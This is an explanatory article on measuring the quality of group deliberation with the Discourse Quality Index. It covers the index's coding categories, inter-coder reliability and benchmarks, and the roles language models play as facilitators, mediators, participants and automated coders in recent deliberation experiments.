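# Measuring the Quality of Deliberation When AI Moderates or Takes Part

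## Deliberation, and the roles AI plays in it

Deliberation is discussion in which people give and weigh reasons about what they should do collectively. Political scientists have tried for more than twenty years to measure how well groups deliberate. Their best-known instrument is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), a coding scheme introduced in 2003 that rates a discussion speech by speech. Researchers have since put language models into such discussions, and some now use the DQI to test whether the models help.

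*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes one such discussion from an experiment in November 2025. Three strangers, under the names Bear, Badger and Alligator, had five minutes in a text chat to agree on how to split a real donation between two animal charities and a charity that houses orphans. A facilitator running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash joined them. Bear, "more an animal person than a kid person", had started with 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Alligator had given everything to the animals but was willing to change. The facilitator restated both splits and asked whether the orphans should get anything. Bear replied that 50/50/0 would be fine too, the facilitator proposed that split, and all three accepted. The facilitator announced a unanimous decision less than three minutes after opening the discussion.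 About forty seconds later, Badger was still giving reasons, including that governments already pay for children's services.

There is mixed evidence on whether the AI improved the discussion. The group agreed quickly, everyone spoke, and Bear was "proud of us". But nobody made a case for the orphans, and the closest thing to an objection was the facilitator's own question about a "symbolic percentage". Anyone scoring the discussion has to decide what good discussion is, and then whose words in the transcript should count towards it.

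### What sets deliberation apart

Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018) define deliberation in *Deliberative Democracy* as mutual communication in which people weigh preferences, values and interests on matters of common concern. They kept the definition minimal so that calling a deliberation bad would not be a contradiction.

Voting counts people's preferences, whereas deliberation may change them. The two are usually combined, so that people talk, agree where they can, and vote on the rest. By then they should at least understand better what the vote is about. But people in a chat room do not always deliberate. In another group from the charity experiment, a facilitator running on GPT-5 mini asked the members for numbers, averaged them, asked them to accept the result, and averaged again, four times in all, until the timer ran out. The discussion contained very few reasons and was closer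 to a vote than to deliberation.

In bargaining, each side uses threats or favours to move the other. Gutmann and Thompson point out in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that nobody seriously proposed to settle a decision to go to war by logrolling, the trading of votes. Debaters do give reasons, but Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025) describe debate as competitive and organised in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, and debaters need not be open to changing their own minds. A parliamentary debate can be full of arguments without the speakers moving towards agreement. Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) introduced the DQI in *Measuring Political Deliberation* and tried it on a House of Commons debate about women's issues, where they found no attempt at compromise in 56 speeches.

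### The rules behind the index

Steenbergen and his co-authors took their standard of good discussion from the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026). It starts from the idea that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including bad side effects. People have to reach that acceptance freely, by giving and criticising reasons, and six rules describe how they would do this under ideal conditions. The index is meant to measure how far real discussions fall short of these rules, as all of them do.

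The first rule is open participation, which means that anyone competent to speak may join, raise any point and challenge any claim, free from coercion. The charity chat met this rule reasonably well. Second, speakers must justify what they ask for with reasons that connect to the conclusion. Badger roughly did this by arguing that the money should go to animal charities because they have fewer fundraisers behind them. Bear cited a fondness for animals, which explains the choice but gives nobody else a reason to share it. Third, speakers should consider the common good, either as the greatest benefit to the greatest number or as help for the worst off. They may appeal to self-interest if they show that it is compatible with the good of others.

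Respect covers the social groups a policy would help, the demands other people make, and the arguments they raise against one's own view. The chat gives little evidence of respect for counterarguments, because no one argued the other side. Participants should also search for agreement, though they need not find it, and Bear and Alligator both did so when they offered to move.

The remaining rule is sincerity, and the same chat shows why it is hard to code. The experimenters had told participants that a group with more internal agreement would have more say over where the money went. Alligator may have been flexible out of open-mindedness or as a sensible tactic, and coders cannot tell which from the transcript. Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out of the DQI because coders cannot observe true preferences, and guessing at them would add error and possibly bias. Bächtiger, Niemeyer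 and colleagues (2010) argue in *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* that this omission also casts doubt on the scores for justification and respect, since a speaker can give careful reasons and speak courteously for purely strategic ends.

Theorists have since revised several of these rules. In Bächtiger and colleagues' 2018 account, mutual respect and the absence of coercion remain largely unchanged. The demand for reasons has widened to include stories and emotion, and a discussion that ends by clarifying a conflict can count as a success. The DQI is based on the older, stricter version.

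### Where the AI comes in, and whose words to score

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) divides the useful jobs for AI into reflection, synthesis and moderation, and argues that in each the AI should support human reasoning and never replace it. The experiments need a slightly finer division, because where the AI enters the deliberation determines which words a measure should cover.

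Some systems support speakers before the group meets. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had people spend seven minutes with a chatbot built on Google's open model gemma-4-31b-it. The chatbot asked them what they knew about a policy, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. They then discussed the policy in groups of three without the chatbot. Its words are not in the group's transcript, so the measure applies to what the humans later write to each other.

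An AI facilitator manages the live discussion without arguing for an option. Computer scientists often call this moderation, but Korre and colleagues note that in their field the word usually means flagging or removing unwanted posts. The human messages are still the ones to score, but they are now mixed with the facilitator's, which can be much longer. In the charity chats where Gemini worked from a bare prompt, the three humans together wrote about 116 words per round and the facilitator about 539. The DQI scores only speech that contains a demand, meaning a proposal about what the group should or should not decide, and a facilitator's question such as "would the group be comfortable with" a 50/50/0 split looks very much like a demand. A coder who scored every message in these chats would therefore be scoring mostly Gemini's text.

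An AI can also facilitate a group without posting in its chat. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which GPT-5 wrote privately to individual members. The group transcript then contains only human words, though the AI has influenced them.

An AI mediator collects people's views and drafts a statement for the group to endorse. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. The group's members may never address one another, in which case there is no exchange to score. A coder can still rate the opinions and criticisms that people send to the system. Because the machine writes the statement, the quality of the statement is poor evidence of how well anyone reasoned.

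An AI participant argues for positions, like any other member. Coders can rate its speeches the same way they rate human speeches, but they should keep its scores separate from the human scores. If three humans each score 1 on the DQI's 0-to-3 scale for justification and an AI member scores 3, including the AI raises the group average from 1 to 1.5, even though the humans' justifications are no better.

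Finally, a language model can do the scoring, as an AI coder. Its scores are then the measurement, so someone has to check them against human judgement. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the same model, gemma-4-31b-it, both prepared the speakers and scored their messages. This is a slight concern because a model might give higher scores to the kind of phrasing it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had humans check a sample of 108 messages.

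### Four things to measure

The DQI measures how people talk, with categories for participation, justification, respect and constructive politics. Cruder methods, such as counting each person's turns, also measure how people talk, and all of these methods require only a transcript.

Measuring how people's reasoning changes requires asking them questions before and after the discussion. Changes of opinion are a weak guide, because a person may shift in response to a sound argument or just to go along with others. Li and colleagues found that participants' opinions moved by almost the same amount whether or not they had talked to the chatbot, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale, and the researchers decline to call such movement good or bad in itself. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) is meant to address this problem by measuring how closely people's agreement on considerations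 matches their agreement on preferences.

The third object of measurement is the group's decision. Researchers can measure how far the members agree, what they chose, and sometimes whether they chose correctly. Córdova and colleagues used a hidden-profile task, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds privately. Groups of three had to pick the best of three job candidates. All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator, in 26 of 46 when GPT-5 facilitated by writing to the whole group, and in 26 of 46 when it wrote to members privately. Few political questions have a known correct answer, so this kind of evidence is rare.

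The last thing to measure is how participants felt about the deliberation. Surveys are cheap, and respondents tend to rate AI favorably. The review *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes discussions on a Stanford platform in which participants rated AI-run sessions as highly as human-run ones, based on their agreement with statements such as "opposing arguments were considered". These ratings are participants' opinions of the discussion, and a transcript might not support them.

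These measures sometimes give conflicting results. In their larger study, with 225 groups, Parisi and colleagues compared two styles of Gemini facilitation with no facilitation. Agreement within groups did not improve significantly, but participants preferred having the facilitator, and many said that it made sure everyone was heard. The variance in the number of turns per member, a simple index of unequal participation, changed little, from 2.2 without a facilitator to 2.4 or 2.1 with one. One charity, the Global Fund for Women, received up to 5.5 percentage points less in facilitated groups. A researcher would have reported success from the survey alone but no effect from the agreement scores alone. Such differences are to be expected if, as Enríquez and colleagues suggest, users prefer validation to challenge, because good deliberation involves a fair amount of challenge.

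### Reading the numbers

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it, and valid if it reflects what it is supposed to reflect. Two people who count the words in every message will get the same result, but the count is a poor measure of the quality of the reasons. Construct validity, which means that a score captures the concept behind it, is harder to establish than reliability. Steenbergen and colleagues argued that their index has construct validity because it closely follows Habermas's theory.

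Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The Commons debate supplies a good example of why raw percentages mislead. The two coders agreed on 89.3% of speeches when they rated respect toward demands, and on exactly 89.3% when they rated respect toward counterarguments. Kappa was 0.844 for demands and only 0.559 for counterarguments. Counterarguments were so rare that both coders mostly wrote "not applicable", and working back from the formula, chance alone would have given them about 76% agreement, against about 31% for demands.

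Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of coders, and on numerical scales it counts small disagreements less than large ones. Three coders who give a speech 2, 2 and 3 lower alpha less than three who give it 0, 2 and 3. Alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In an unusual use of alpha, Parisi and colleagues treated the three members of a group as the coders and their allocations as the codes. If Bear, Badger and Alligator all enter 50/50/0 after the chat, alpha is 1. In that experiment, a high alpha indicates consensus in the group and is not evidence of good measurement.

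Cohen's d measures the size of an effect as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores. Li and colleagues report d = 0.31 for the DQI scores of groups whose members had talked to the chatbot, compared with groups that had watched an unrelated video. They calculate that 61.8% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen video group about 59% of the time. The effect is real but modest, too small to detect by reading two transcripts.

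One insult or generous compromise can change the quality of everybody's next message, so three members of a group are not three independent pieces of evidence. With groups of size *m*, a sample of *N* people is equivalent to roughly *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between groups. Li and colleagues had 1,173 participants in 391 groups. If half the variation lay between groups, those participants would be equivalent to about 587 independent people, and if all of it did, to 391. It is safest to treat the group as the unit of analysis, as they did for their main result, although this makes samples look smaller and margins of error wider. For example, the 32.6% success rate of the unaided hiring groups comes from 138 people but only 46 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 47%.

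## How the Discourse Quality Index scores speech

Steenbergen and colleagues designed the DQI for parliamentary debates, which leave a full written record. A coder splits the record into speeches, discards those that contain no demand, and scores the rest in seven categories.

### Finding the demands

A speech is whatever one person says at one point in the debate, including an interruption. If someone speaks five times, the coder scores five speeches, even if the codes are the same. In a text chat the nearest equivalent is a single message, and Li and colleagues scored their groups message by message. But people in a chat often spread an argument over several messages, so a demand may be in one message and the reason for it in the next.

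Demands come first because discourse ethics is about norms, and a demand is the part of a speech that states what ought to happen. Clarifying questions and remarks on unrelated subjects make no demand, so coders discard them, though they may note friendly or hostile asides. The more detailed instructions in *Discourse Quality Index (DQI)* (Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2009) require coders to support each code with quotations from the speech and, if a debate covers several issues, to score each issue on its own sheet.

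People often make demands indirectly. In the Commons debate on women's issues, the Conservative MP Jacqui Lait asked a colleague whether she agreed that parents could spend a childcare allowance on washing machines if, as rumoured, they would not need receipts to claim it. The coders read this as a demand that claimants produce receipts. Coders therefore have to do some interpretation to find demands, although in that debate both coders picked out the same 56 speeches as containing them.

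### The seven categories

| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: interruption of the speaker; 1: normal participation |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1 (inferior): a reason without a complete link to the demand, or only illustrations; 2 (qualified): one complete justification; 3 (sophisticated): two or more complete justifications |
| Content of justifications | 0: interests of a group or constituency; 1: neutral; 2a: common good as the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: common good as help for the least advantaged |
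| Respect toward groups | 0: only negative statements; 1: no explicit statement either way; 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect toward demands | 0, 1 and 2, as for groups |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: acknowledges but degrades them; 2: acknowledges them neutrally; 3: acknowledges and values them |
| Constructive politics | 0 (positional): no attempt at compromise; 1 (alternative proposal): a compromise that belongs to a different agenda; 2 (mediating proposal): a compromise that fits the current agenda |

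Coders score participation as 0 only when a speaker complains about an interruption or a formal decision cuts the speaker off. Running out of time does not count. MPs interrupted one another during the women's debate, but nobody complained, so all 56 speeches received a 1. Steiner's *Newest version of Discourse Quality Index (DQI)* (2012) adapted the category for experiments with ordinary citizens, in which coders also time each speech and treat yawning or private conversations as constraints if the speaker seems to mind. These rules do not work well for text chat, where nobody can talk over anyone else. Li and colleagues replaced participation with "engagement", which is 1 if a message responds to what others have written and 0 otherwise.

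The level of justification depends on how completely a speaker connects the demand to a reason, not on how good the reason is. Lait's question received a 1, because she hinted that parents would misspend the money but offered no argument or evidence that they would. A Liberal Democrat received a 2 for arguing that taxing men and women separately would help abused women find the courage to leave home. A Labour MP who wanted family-friendly employment policies to cover fathers gave three reasons and received a 3. One was simply that some parents want to look after their own children, so a "complete" justification can be very short. Speakers can leave the link unstated if the coder has no reasonable doubt that everyone in the debate understood it.

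The numbers in the content category are labels, and a speech can receive several of them. A coder assigns 0 whenever a speaker refers to a group's interests, which every speech in a debate about women did. The 0 does not count against a speaker who also appeals to the common good. For example, one MP criticised a cut to single-parent benefit by describing people on income support with no savings (2b). She then argued that forcing carers out to work was not in the interests of society as a whole (2a).

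The respect scales are deliberately crude. A speaker who makes one positive statement about a group scores a 2, however many negative ones they also make. Steenbergen and colleagues considered weighing positive statements against negative ones, but found that coders had trouble agreeing on the balance. In the Commons, sarcasm about another speaker's proposal was enough for a 0 on respect toward demands. Coders skip this category when the agenda has only one demand and the speaker supports it.

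Coders score respect toward counterarguments only if someone has raised an objection or the speaker anticipates one. The minister who opened the debate received a 3 for telling a Conservative critic that she had raised "an important issue" about pensions. A Conservative received a 2 for replying "I hear what the hon. Lady says", without answering the point. When an opponent claimed that the position of women had improved over twenty years, a Labour MP replied only that she saw no reason for complacency. She received a 0 because the coders judged that her reply missed his claim. It seems odd that a polite phrase can score higher than an attempt to answer.

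Every speech in the women's debate was positional, so the examples of compromise come from other debates. In 1996 a Republican in the US House of Representatives opposed a higher minimum wage and suggested a larger tax credit for low earners. This was an alternative proposal because the tax code was not under debate. A Labour MP who wanted to ban hunting with dogs made a mediating proposal when he offered Welsh sheep farmers an exemption for flushing out foxes. The later version that Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs describe in *Discourse Quality Index* has a fourth level, for speakers who call for compromise without proposing one.

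### Two messages and a question

Suppose a group is discussing whether its city should make the buses free. Tom argues for keeping the fares because they pay for the evening buses. Kim then writes, "Buses should just be free." Omar writes, "Let's make buses free for people on low incomes, because the fare stops some of them from taking jobs across town. Tom has a good point about the evening buses, so everyone else should keep paying."

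Both messages contain a demand, so a coder would score both.

| Category | Kim | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0: gives no reason | 3: gives a complete reason for each of two demands |
| Content of justifications | 1: neutral | 0 and 2b: names a group, which is a disadvantaged one |
| Respect toward groups | 1: no explicit statement | 1: no explicit praise or criticism of people on low incomes |
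| Respect toward demands | 1: no comment on Tom's proposal | 1: no explicit comment on Tom's proposal |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: ignores the evening buses | 3: calls Tom's argument a good point |
| Constructive politics | 0: no attempt at compromise | 2: offers a compromise on the bus fares |

Some of these codes are debatable. Another coder might read "a good point" as praise for Tom's proposal as well as his argument, and give Omar a 2 for respect toward demands.

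Now a facilitator asks, "What would free buses mean for people who rarely use them?" This could be the most useful message in the chat, since it brings in people nobody has mentioned. But the coder leaves it out because it proposes nothing and so contains no demand. Leaving it out doesn't lower the group's average, as a score of 0 would. If the question improves the discussion, that can show only in the scores of the people who reply.

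If the facilitator had asked, "Could everyone accept free buses at weekends?", the question would probably be coded differently. The Commons coders found demands in questions, and this one proposes a compromise the group could adopt, so a coder could reasonably give it a 2 for constructive politics. An AI facilitator would therefore get no credit for a neutral question and a high code for suggesting an outcome, which is another reason to exclude its messages from the group's score.

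Some researchers do not apply the demand rule strictly. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) object that the DQI excludes clarifying questions, which may contribute to the quality of a discussion. Li and colleagues scored any message that "engages with the policy under discussion" and excluded procedural remarks. The neutral question about people who rarely use buses might well meet that criterion. Two studies that report DQI scores can therefore differ in which messages they include.

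### How well the coders agreed

The Commons debate on 27 February 1998 lasted about five hours. Jürg Steiner and Marco Steenbergen, two of the index's four designers, coded it separately. They then met to settle their differences, but the reliability figures use the codes they assigned before meeting.

The coders made nine judgements about each speech, one for each category except content, which needed three because they decided separately whether each kind of appeal was present. Across the 56 speeches, they agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%.

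This figure slightly overstates the coders' agreement. Everyone participated normally, every speech referred to a group's interests, and nobody tried to compromise, so a third of the judgements never varied. Without those, the coders agreed on 293 of 336 judgements, or about 87%. They agreed least often about the level of justification, giving the same code to 41 of the 56 speeches (73%, kappa 0.615). Agreement was 87.5% both for respect toward groups (kappa 0.746) and for whether a speech appealed to the common good and what kind of appeal it made (kappa 0.775).

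The test gives little information about respect toward counterarguments, the category with the lowest kappa. Both coders thought it applied in only five speeches. Five of their six disagreements were about whether there was a counterargument to respond to. Coders could have the same problem with chats, where objections are often half-stated.

Overall, the agreement is good for a task that requires so much interpretation. But it was measured on one debate, between two coders who had written the rules themselves, and coders who know only the written instructions might agree less. Later results are reassuring. In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) report respectable agreement among three independent coders who used an updated version on discussions between ordinary citizens.

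Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009), in *Conclusion and research outlook*, accept that agreement between coders does not prove that the index measures deliberation. They offer a different kind of evidence. If the index measures what theorists mean by deliberation, its scores should vary with the conditions that theorists think matter, and to a large extent they did. The researchers conclude only that they are "on the right path".

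### Why there is no code for sincerity

Coders do not score sincerity, because a transcript shows only speakers' stated preferences. Steenbergen and colleagues suggest that coders note their impressions of sincerity next to the codes but not let them affect the score.

Omar therefore gets the same codes whether he cares about people on low incomes or owns a warehouse across town that needs workers. Bächtiger and colleagues report that later researchers did code sincerity and that their coders agreed about 80% of the time, though coders can share a mistaken impression.

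### Combining the categories

Steenbergen and colleagues expected the categories to rise and fall together, which would let researchers combine some or all of them into a scale. For the Commons debate, they dropped the parts that never varied and reduced appeals to the common good to a yes or no (1 or 0). They added this score to those for level of justification (0 to 3) and respect toward groups (0 to 2), giving a total from 0 to 6. The three scores were strongly correlated, at 0.79 on average.

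Kim scores 1 on this scale, for not insulting anyone, and Omar scores 5. In the Commons debate, the average speech scored just under 4 and the lowest scored 1. The main speakers averaged 5.5 and everyone else 2.9. The difference may partly reflect length, since a brief intervention has little room for two complete justifications.

A second version added respect toward counterarguments, which raises the maximum to 9 and gives Omar 8 and Kim 1. Only ten of the 56 speeches had all the codes this version required. Respect toward demands did not fit either version, because it was negatively correlated with everything else. The researchers wondered whether Britain's competitive politics or the recent election explained this, but the correlations came from only nine speeches and may mean very little.

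Bächtiger and colleagues describe a re-analysis of a larger set of 29 parliamentary debates from Switzerland, the United States and Germany, in which the categories formed two clusters. Sophisticated justifications tended to accompany appeals to the common good (a correlation of 0.61), and respect tended to accompany constructive politics (0.39). The correlation between sophisticated justifications and respect was only 0.08. Public debates scored higher on reasons and the common good, while closed meetings scored higher on respect and compromise. A higher total may therefore mean that speakers gave better reasons or that they were just more polite, so Steiner and colleagues often analysed the categories separately.

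There is also no agreed way to calculate a total. Bächtiger and colleagues explain that researchers should add the codes if each quality is worth the same, multiply them if deliberation requires every quality, and take the highest code if any one quality is enough. If researchers multiplied all the categories, every speech in the Commons debate would score zero, because every speech has a 0 for constructive politics.

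Current AI research uses different totals. Li and colleagues add up the codes for each message and average the sums over the group's messages. Justification can then contribute three points and engagement only one. Shizgal and colleagues, who used language models to score committee meetings of the Israeli parliament, first put every category on the same scale from 1 to 4. If a category runs from *y*ₘᵢₙ to *y*ₘₐₓ, a code of *y* becomes

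1 + 3(*y* − *y*ₘᵢₙ) / (*y*ₘₐₓ − *y*ₘᵢₙ).

Omar's 1 for respect toward groups, the middle of a scale from 0 to 2, becomes 2.5. Averaging the categories then gives each equal weight. Both methods are defensible, but their totals cannot be compared with each other or with the Commons scores.

Another option is to rank the qualities so that one cannot make up for the lack of another. Bächtiger and colleagues propose a scale on which people who give no decent reason score 0, however courteous they are. Those who give a reason score 1, or 2 if they also refer to what others have argued. A sophisticated justification with such a reference scores 3, or 4 if the reference is explicitly respectful. On these messages alone, Kim would score 0 and Omar 4. When the researchers applied the scale to 180 participants in Europolis, a 2009 meeting of European citizens, 28% scored 4 and 22% scored 0. Each score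 has a plain meaning, but the scale ignores the common good and constructive politics.

Gerber and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing for the same meeting. They treated each standard, such as giving a sophisticated justification, as a test question that a speaker passes by meeting the standard at least once. If *P* is the probability that speaker *i* meets standard *j*, then

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = γⱼ(βᵢ − αⱼ),

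where βᵢ is the speaker's deliberative ability, αⱼ is the difficulty of the standard, and γⱼ is how sharply the standard separates able speakers from less able ones. A standard unrelated to the others would have a γ near zero. In this analysis the standards did hang together, so that people who justified their views well also tended to be respectful. That is compatible with the two clusters in the parliamentary data, because a person can show different qualities in different speeches. Requiring each standard only once is also fairly lenient, and it gives people who speak often more chances to pass.

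### What counts as a good score

Total scores on the Discourse Quality Index can show that one debate scored higher than another, but not whether either was good enough. Bächtiger and Lindell quote the political theorist John Dryzek, who wrote in 2007 that the index is "just a comparative measure". No theory specifies how many speeches must contain a complete justification before a debate counts as reasoned. Researchers can still use the index in experiments, because comparing groups requires no such threshold. In the study by Li and colleagues, the chatbot groups scored higher than the groups that had watched a video, but this does not show whether either set of groups deliberated well.

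Bächtiger and Lindell suggest using well-studied human discussions as benchmarks. Europolis was a deliberative poll, in which randomly selected citizens received balanced information, questioned experts and talked in small groups with trained facilitators. Its scores come from discussions of migration in 13 of those groups. The parliamentary figures cover debates in Switzerland, Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom, mostly from the 1990s. The best-practice case is a Swiss committee that met in private to discuss a constitutional article on languages.

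| Share of speeches | Europolis (943 speeches) | Parliaments (4,805) | Swiss committee (158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 18.5% | 14.7% | 10.1% |
| Sophisticated justification | 9.2% | 30.1% | 45.6% |
| In-depth justification | 0.9% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| No respect | 4.2% | 23.6% | 9.5% |
| Explicit respect | 15.9% | 11.7% | 26.0% |

"In-depth" is an extra level above "sophisticated", and the respect rows cover respect for other people's arguments. Politicians gave sophisticated justifications about three times as often as citizens did, but were also disrespectful five to six times as often. Bächtiger and Lindell do not regard either pattern as a failure. Politicians have more time and resources to prepare, and public parliamentary debates exist largely to set out reasons at length. Europolis is the fairer comparison for experiments in which ordinary people discuss a policy. Even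 with good support, it is normal there for about one speech in ten to include a sophisticated justification.

These figures are only rough guides. Gerber and colleagues coded every speech in their Europolis groups, whereas the instructions for the parliamentary debates excluded speeches without a demand, which could explain some of the gap in justification. The Europolis coders also ranked degrading an argument below ignoring it, the reverse of the original order, so "no respect" may not mean quite the same thing in both columns. The published parliamentary figures for respect, including 71.8% for implicit respect, add up to about 107%, so at least one must be wrong. These problems probably don't explain the whole difference between 4.2% and 23.6%, but small differences from the benchmarks mean little.

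The best-practice case also gives some idea of a realistic target. Independent coders singled out four of the Swiss committee's sessions as close to the deliberative ideal. In those sessions, 68% of speeches contained a sophisticated or in-depth justification, and 5% gave no reason. Only 39% showed explicit respect for other people's arguments.

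## What the index leaves out, and measures of listening and equality

The DQI doesn't code whether reasons are true, whether anyone listened, or whether the group took some members less seriously than others. A committee could therefore score as high as the best Swiss sessions by giving complete, courteous reasons that were false. Researchers have known about most of these gaps for years. Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs (2022) discuss them, and the codes that later researchers added, in a chapter reappraising the index in the handbook *Research Methods in Deliberative Democracy* (Ercan, Asenbaum and colleagues, 2022).

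### Whether the reasons are sound

Suppose Omar had told the bus group that fares cover only 2% of the cost of running the buses, so the city would hardly miss the money. Coders would score this as a complete justification, a 2, even if the true figure were 40%. The designers chose on principle to have coders judge only the form of an argument. Bächtiger and colleagues explained in 2010 that in Habermas's theory only the participants can decide what counts as a good reason, so a coder who marked an argument as weak would be joining the debate.

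They defended form as a usable stand-in for quality, because a good argument must connect its reasons to its conclusion. If so, low codes are more trustworthy than high ones. But they also described two ways form can mislead. A speaker can score a 3 by piling up reasons to hide the weakness of the main one. And people often skip steps that everyone present would find obvious, so a good argument can look incomplete. Coders can allow for this only if they recognise the missing step, and an outsider who has never used the city's buses may not. This second problem makes low codes less trustworthy, and is probably worst in chats, where people write briefly.

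In 2018, Neblo and colleagues had coders of differing political views judge directly whether arguments were sound. The coders agreed about 80% of the time. If they were choosing between yes and no, and each answer was equally common, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6, about the same as the Commons coders' kappa for level of justification. The mix of political views makes it less likely that the coders agreed only because they shared a bias, but they could still have missed factual errors, since people on both sides could believe Omar's 2%.

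Another approach is to record where claims come from. In *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, Stromer-Galley (2007) developed a coding scheme that covers reasoned opinions, sources, disagreement, equality, topic and engagement. She applied it to 23 online groups in Pittsburgh that talked over headsets in 2004 about what to do with the city's half-empty schools. Her coders divided each turn into "thoughts". For example, a speaker who greets the group, supports a school merger and then asks for help with the sound has expressed three thoughts, but only the second concerns the problem under discussion.

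Participants drew on personal stories in 1,020 thoughts, on the briefing documents in 613, on what other participants had said in 194, and on the mass media in 88. Everyone had read the briefing and could challenge a claim based on it, whereas a personal experience is hard to dispute. The counts therefore show how much of the discussion the group could have checked, though not whether the claims were true. Stromer-Galley chose not to code the accuracy or quality of reasons, and she accepted even minimal ones, such as saying that a plan is good "because I think it solves the problems we face." By that standard, participants elaborated on 84% of their opinions. Her two coders had an easier question to answer than the Commons coders did when judging the level of justification, and they reached a much higher kappa of 0.86.

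The scheme also showed that about 59% of what participants said was off the assigned topic. The moderators contributed to this, because 21% of their thoughts were questions about other subjects and only 9% were questions about the four options on the table. DQI coders discard unrelated remarks, so a group that spent most of its session off topic could still get a good average.

### Stories and sarcasm

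The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young objected that calm, general argument is a style that suits the privileged. They wanted testimony, storytelling and rhetoric to count as well. If a woman tells the bus group how her mother missed three hospital appointments because she could not afford the fare, but makes no demand, a coder following the original rules discards her message. If she adds "so the buses should be free", her message probably gets a 1, the code for a demand supported only by an illustration.

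Later versions of the DQI include a code for personal narratives and experiences. Coders can apply it easily, but it records only that someone told a story. In their 2010 article, Bächtiger and colleagues suggested that a story belongs in deliberation if it adds information or a perspective that the group would otherwise lack, gives a hearing to people who are unfairly disadvantaged in making their case, or builds the trust that later argument needs. The hospital story meets the first of these conditions, but the group still has to argue about whether it supports free buses for everybody or only free travel to hospital. Bächtiger and colleagues therefore proposed dividing a discussion into stretches. Stories would be welcome early on, and the whole discussion would count as deliberation if at least one stretch met the stricter standard.

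Adding a code for storytelling may help disadvantaged speakers less than Sanders and Young hoped. When Gerber and colleagues analysed Europolis, they found that telling a story was the easiest standard to meet, and that people who gave sophisticated justifications tended to tell stories too. The code would therefore raise the scores of many people who already scored well.

Rhetoric is harder to score. In the Commons debate on women's issues, a Conservative MP argued against quotas for women. A Labour MP flatteringly agreed that quotas lower standards, and cited as evidence the quotas for men that had operated for centuries. Bächtiger and colleagues read this as sarcasm that showed no respect. It is also an effective counterargument, and theorists with a broader view of deliberation would accept the sarcasm as part of the argument. The reverse problem arises in some parliamentary chambers,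 where norms of civility are so strong that members praise each other's arguments out of habit. A coder who did not know the chamber would score this surface respect too generously.

### Replies and whole conversations

The original DQI measures interaction only by how respectfully speakers treat counterarguments, which Bächtiger, Gerber and Fournier-Tombs concede is not sharp enough. They describe two additions. Pedrini and colleagues coded whether speakers refer to another participant and whether they refer to that participant's argument. "As Tom said, this is complicated" refers to Tom but not to his argument. Himmelroos and Christensen looked for reflection, where a speaker builds a counterargument into their own reasoning or weighs arguments against each other. Omar does this when he keeps fares for most passengers because of Tom's point about the evening buses.

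The Pittsburgh groups show why the distinction is useful, because participants replied to each other much more often than they visibly built on what others had said. They responded to an earlier speaker in 83% of their turns and started a new topic in only 6%, which suggests a lively exchange. But they used another participant's idea to support their own view in only 194 of about 6,300 thoughts. Some borrowing surely went unacknowledged, so the true number is higher.

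Averages also leave out the order of events. Suppose the six messages in one chat score 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 for justification, and those in another score 3, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. Both chats average 1.5, although justification improved in the first and got worse in the second. John Gastil, who studies small groups, wrote in 1993 that they deliberate well only in "brief, brilliant flashes". Jaramillo and Steiner therefore had coders look for the moments when a discussion moves from a low level to a high one or back again. This method suits the way people talk, but coders have to interpret the whole context to find such moments, which leaves more room for disagreement.

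A more radical change is to score whole conversations instead of single messages. *What is a Good Conversation?*, a study by Berk, Tomas-Valiente Jorda and colleagues led from ETH Zurich, used language models to rate discussions from three online outlets. The models rated deliberative quality better when given whole conversations than when given each comment separately, especially for reciprocity and respect. This is unsurprising, because "great idea" can be praise or mockery depending on the previous message. The drawback is that a researcher cannot divide a conversation's score among the participants, and so cannot tell which of them made the discussion better, or whether an AI participant did.

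### Listening

Scudder (2022), in *Measuring Democratic Listening*, points out that earlier measures equate not responding with not listening. Silence is poor evidence that a person wasn't listening, because people may say nothing when the speaker has convinced or offended them, or when somebody else is monopolising the discussion. A reply is some evidence of listening, while being in the room shows only that a person had the opportunity to listen. A change of mind also suggests that someone listened, but people can listen carefully and still disagree.

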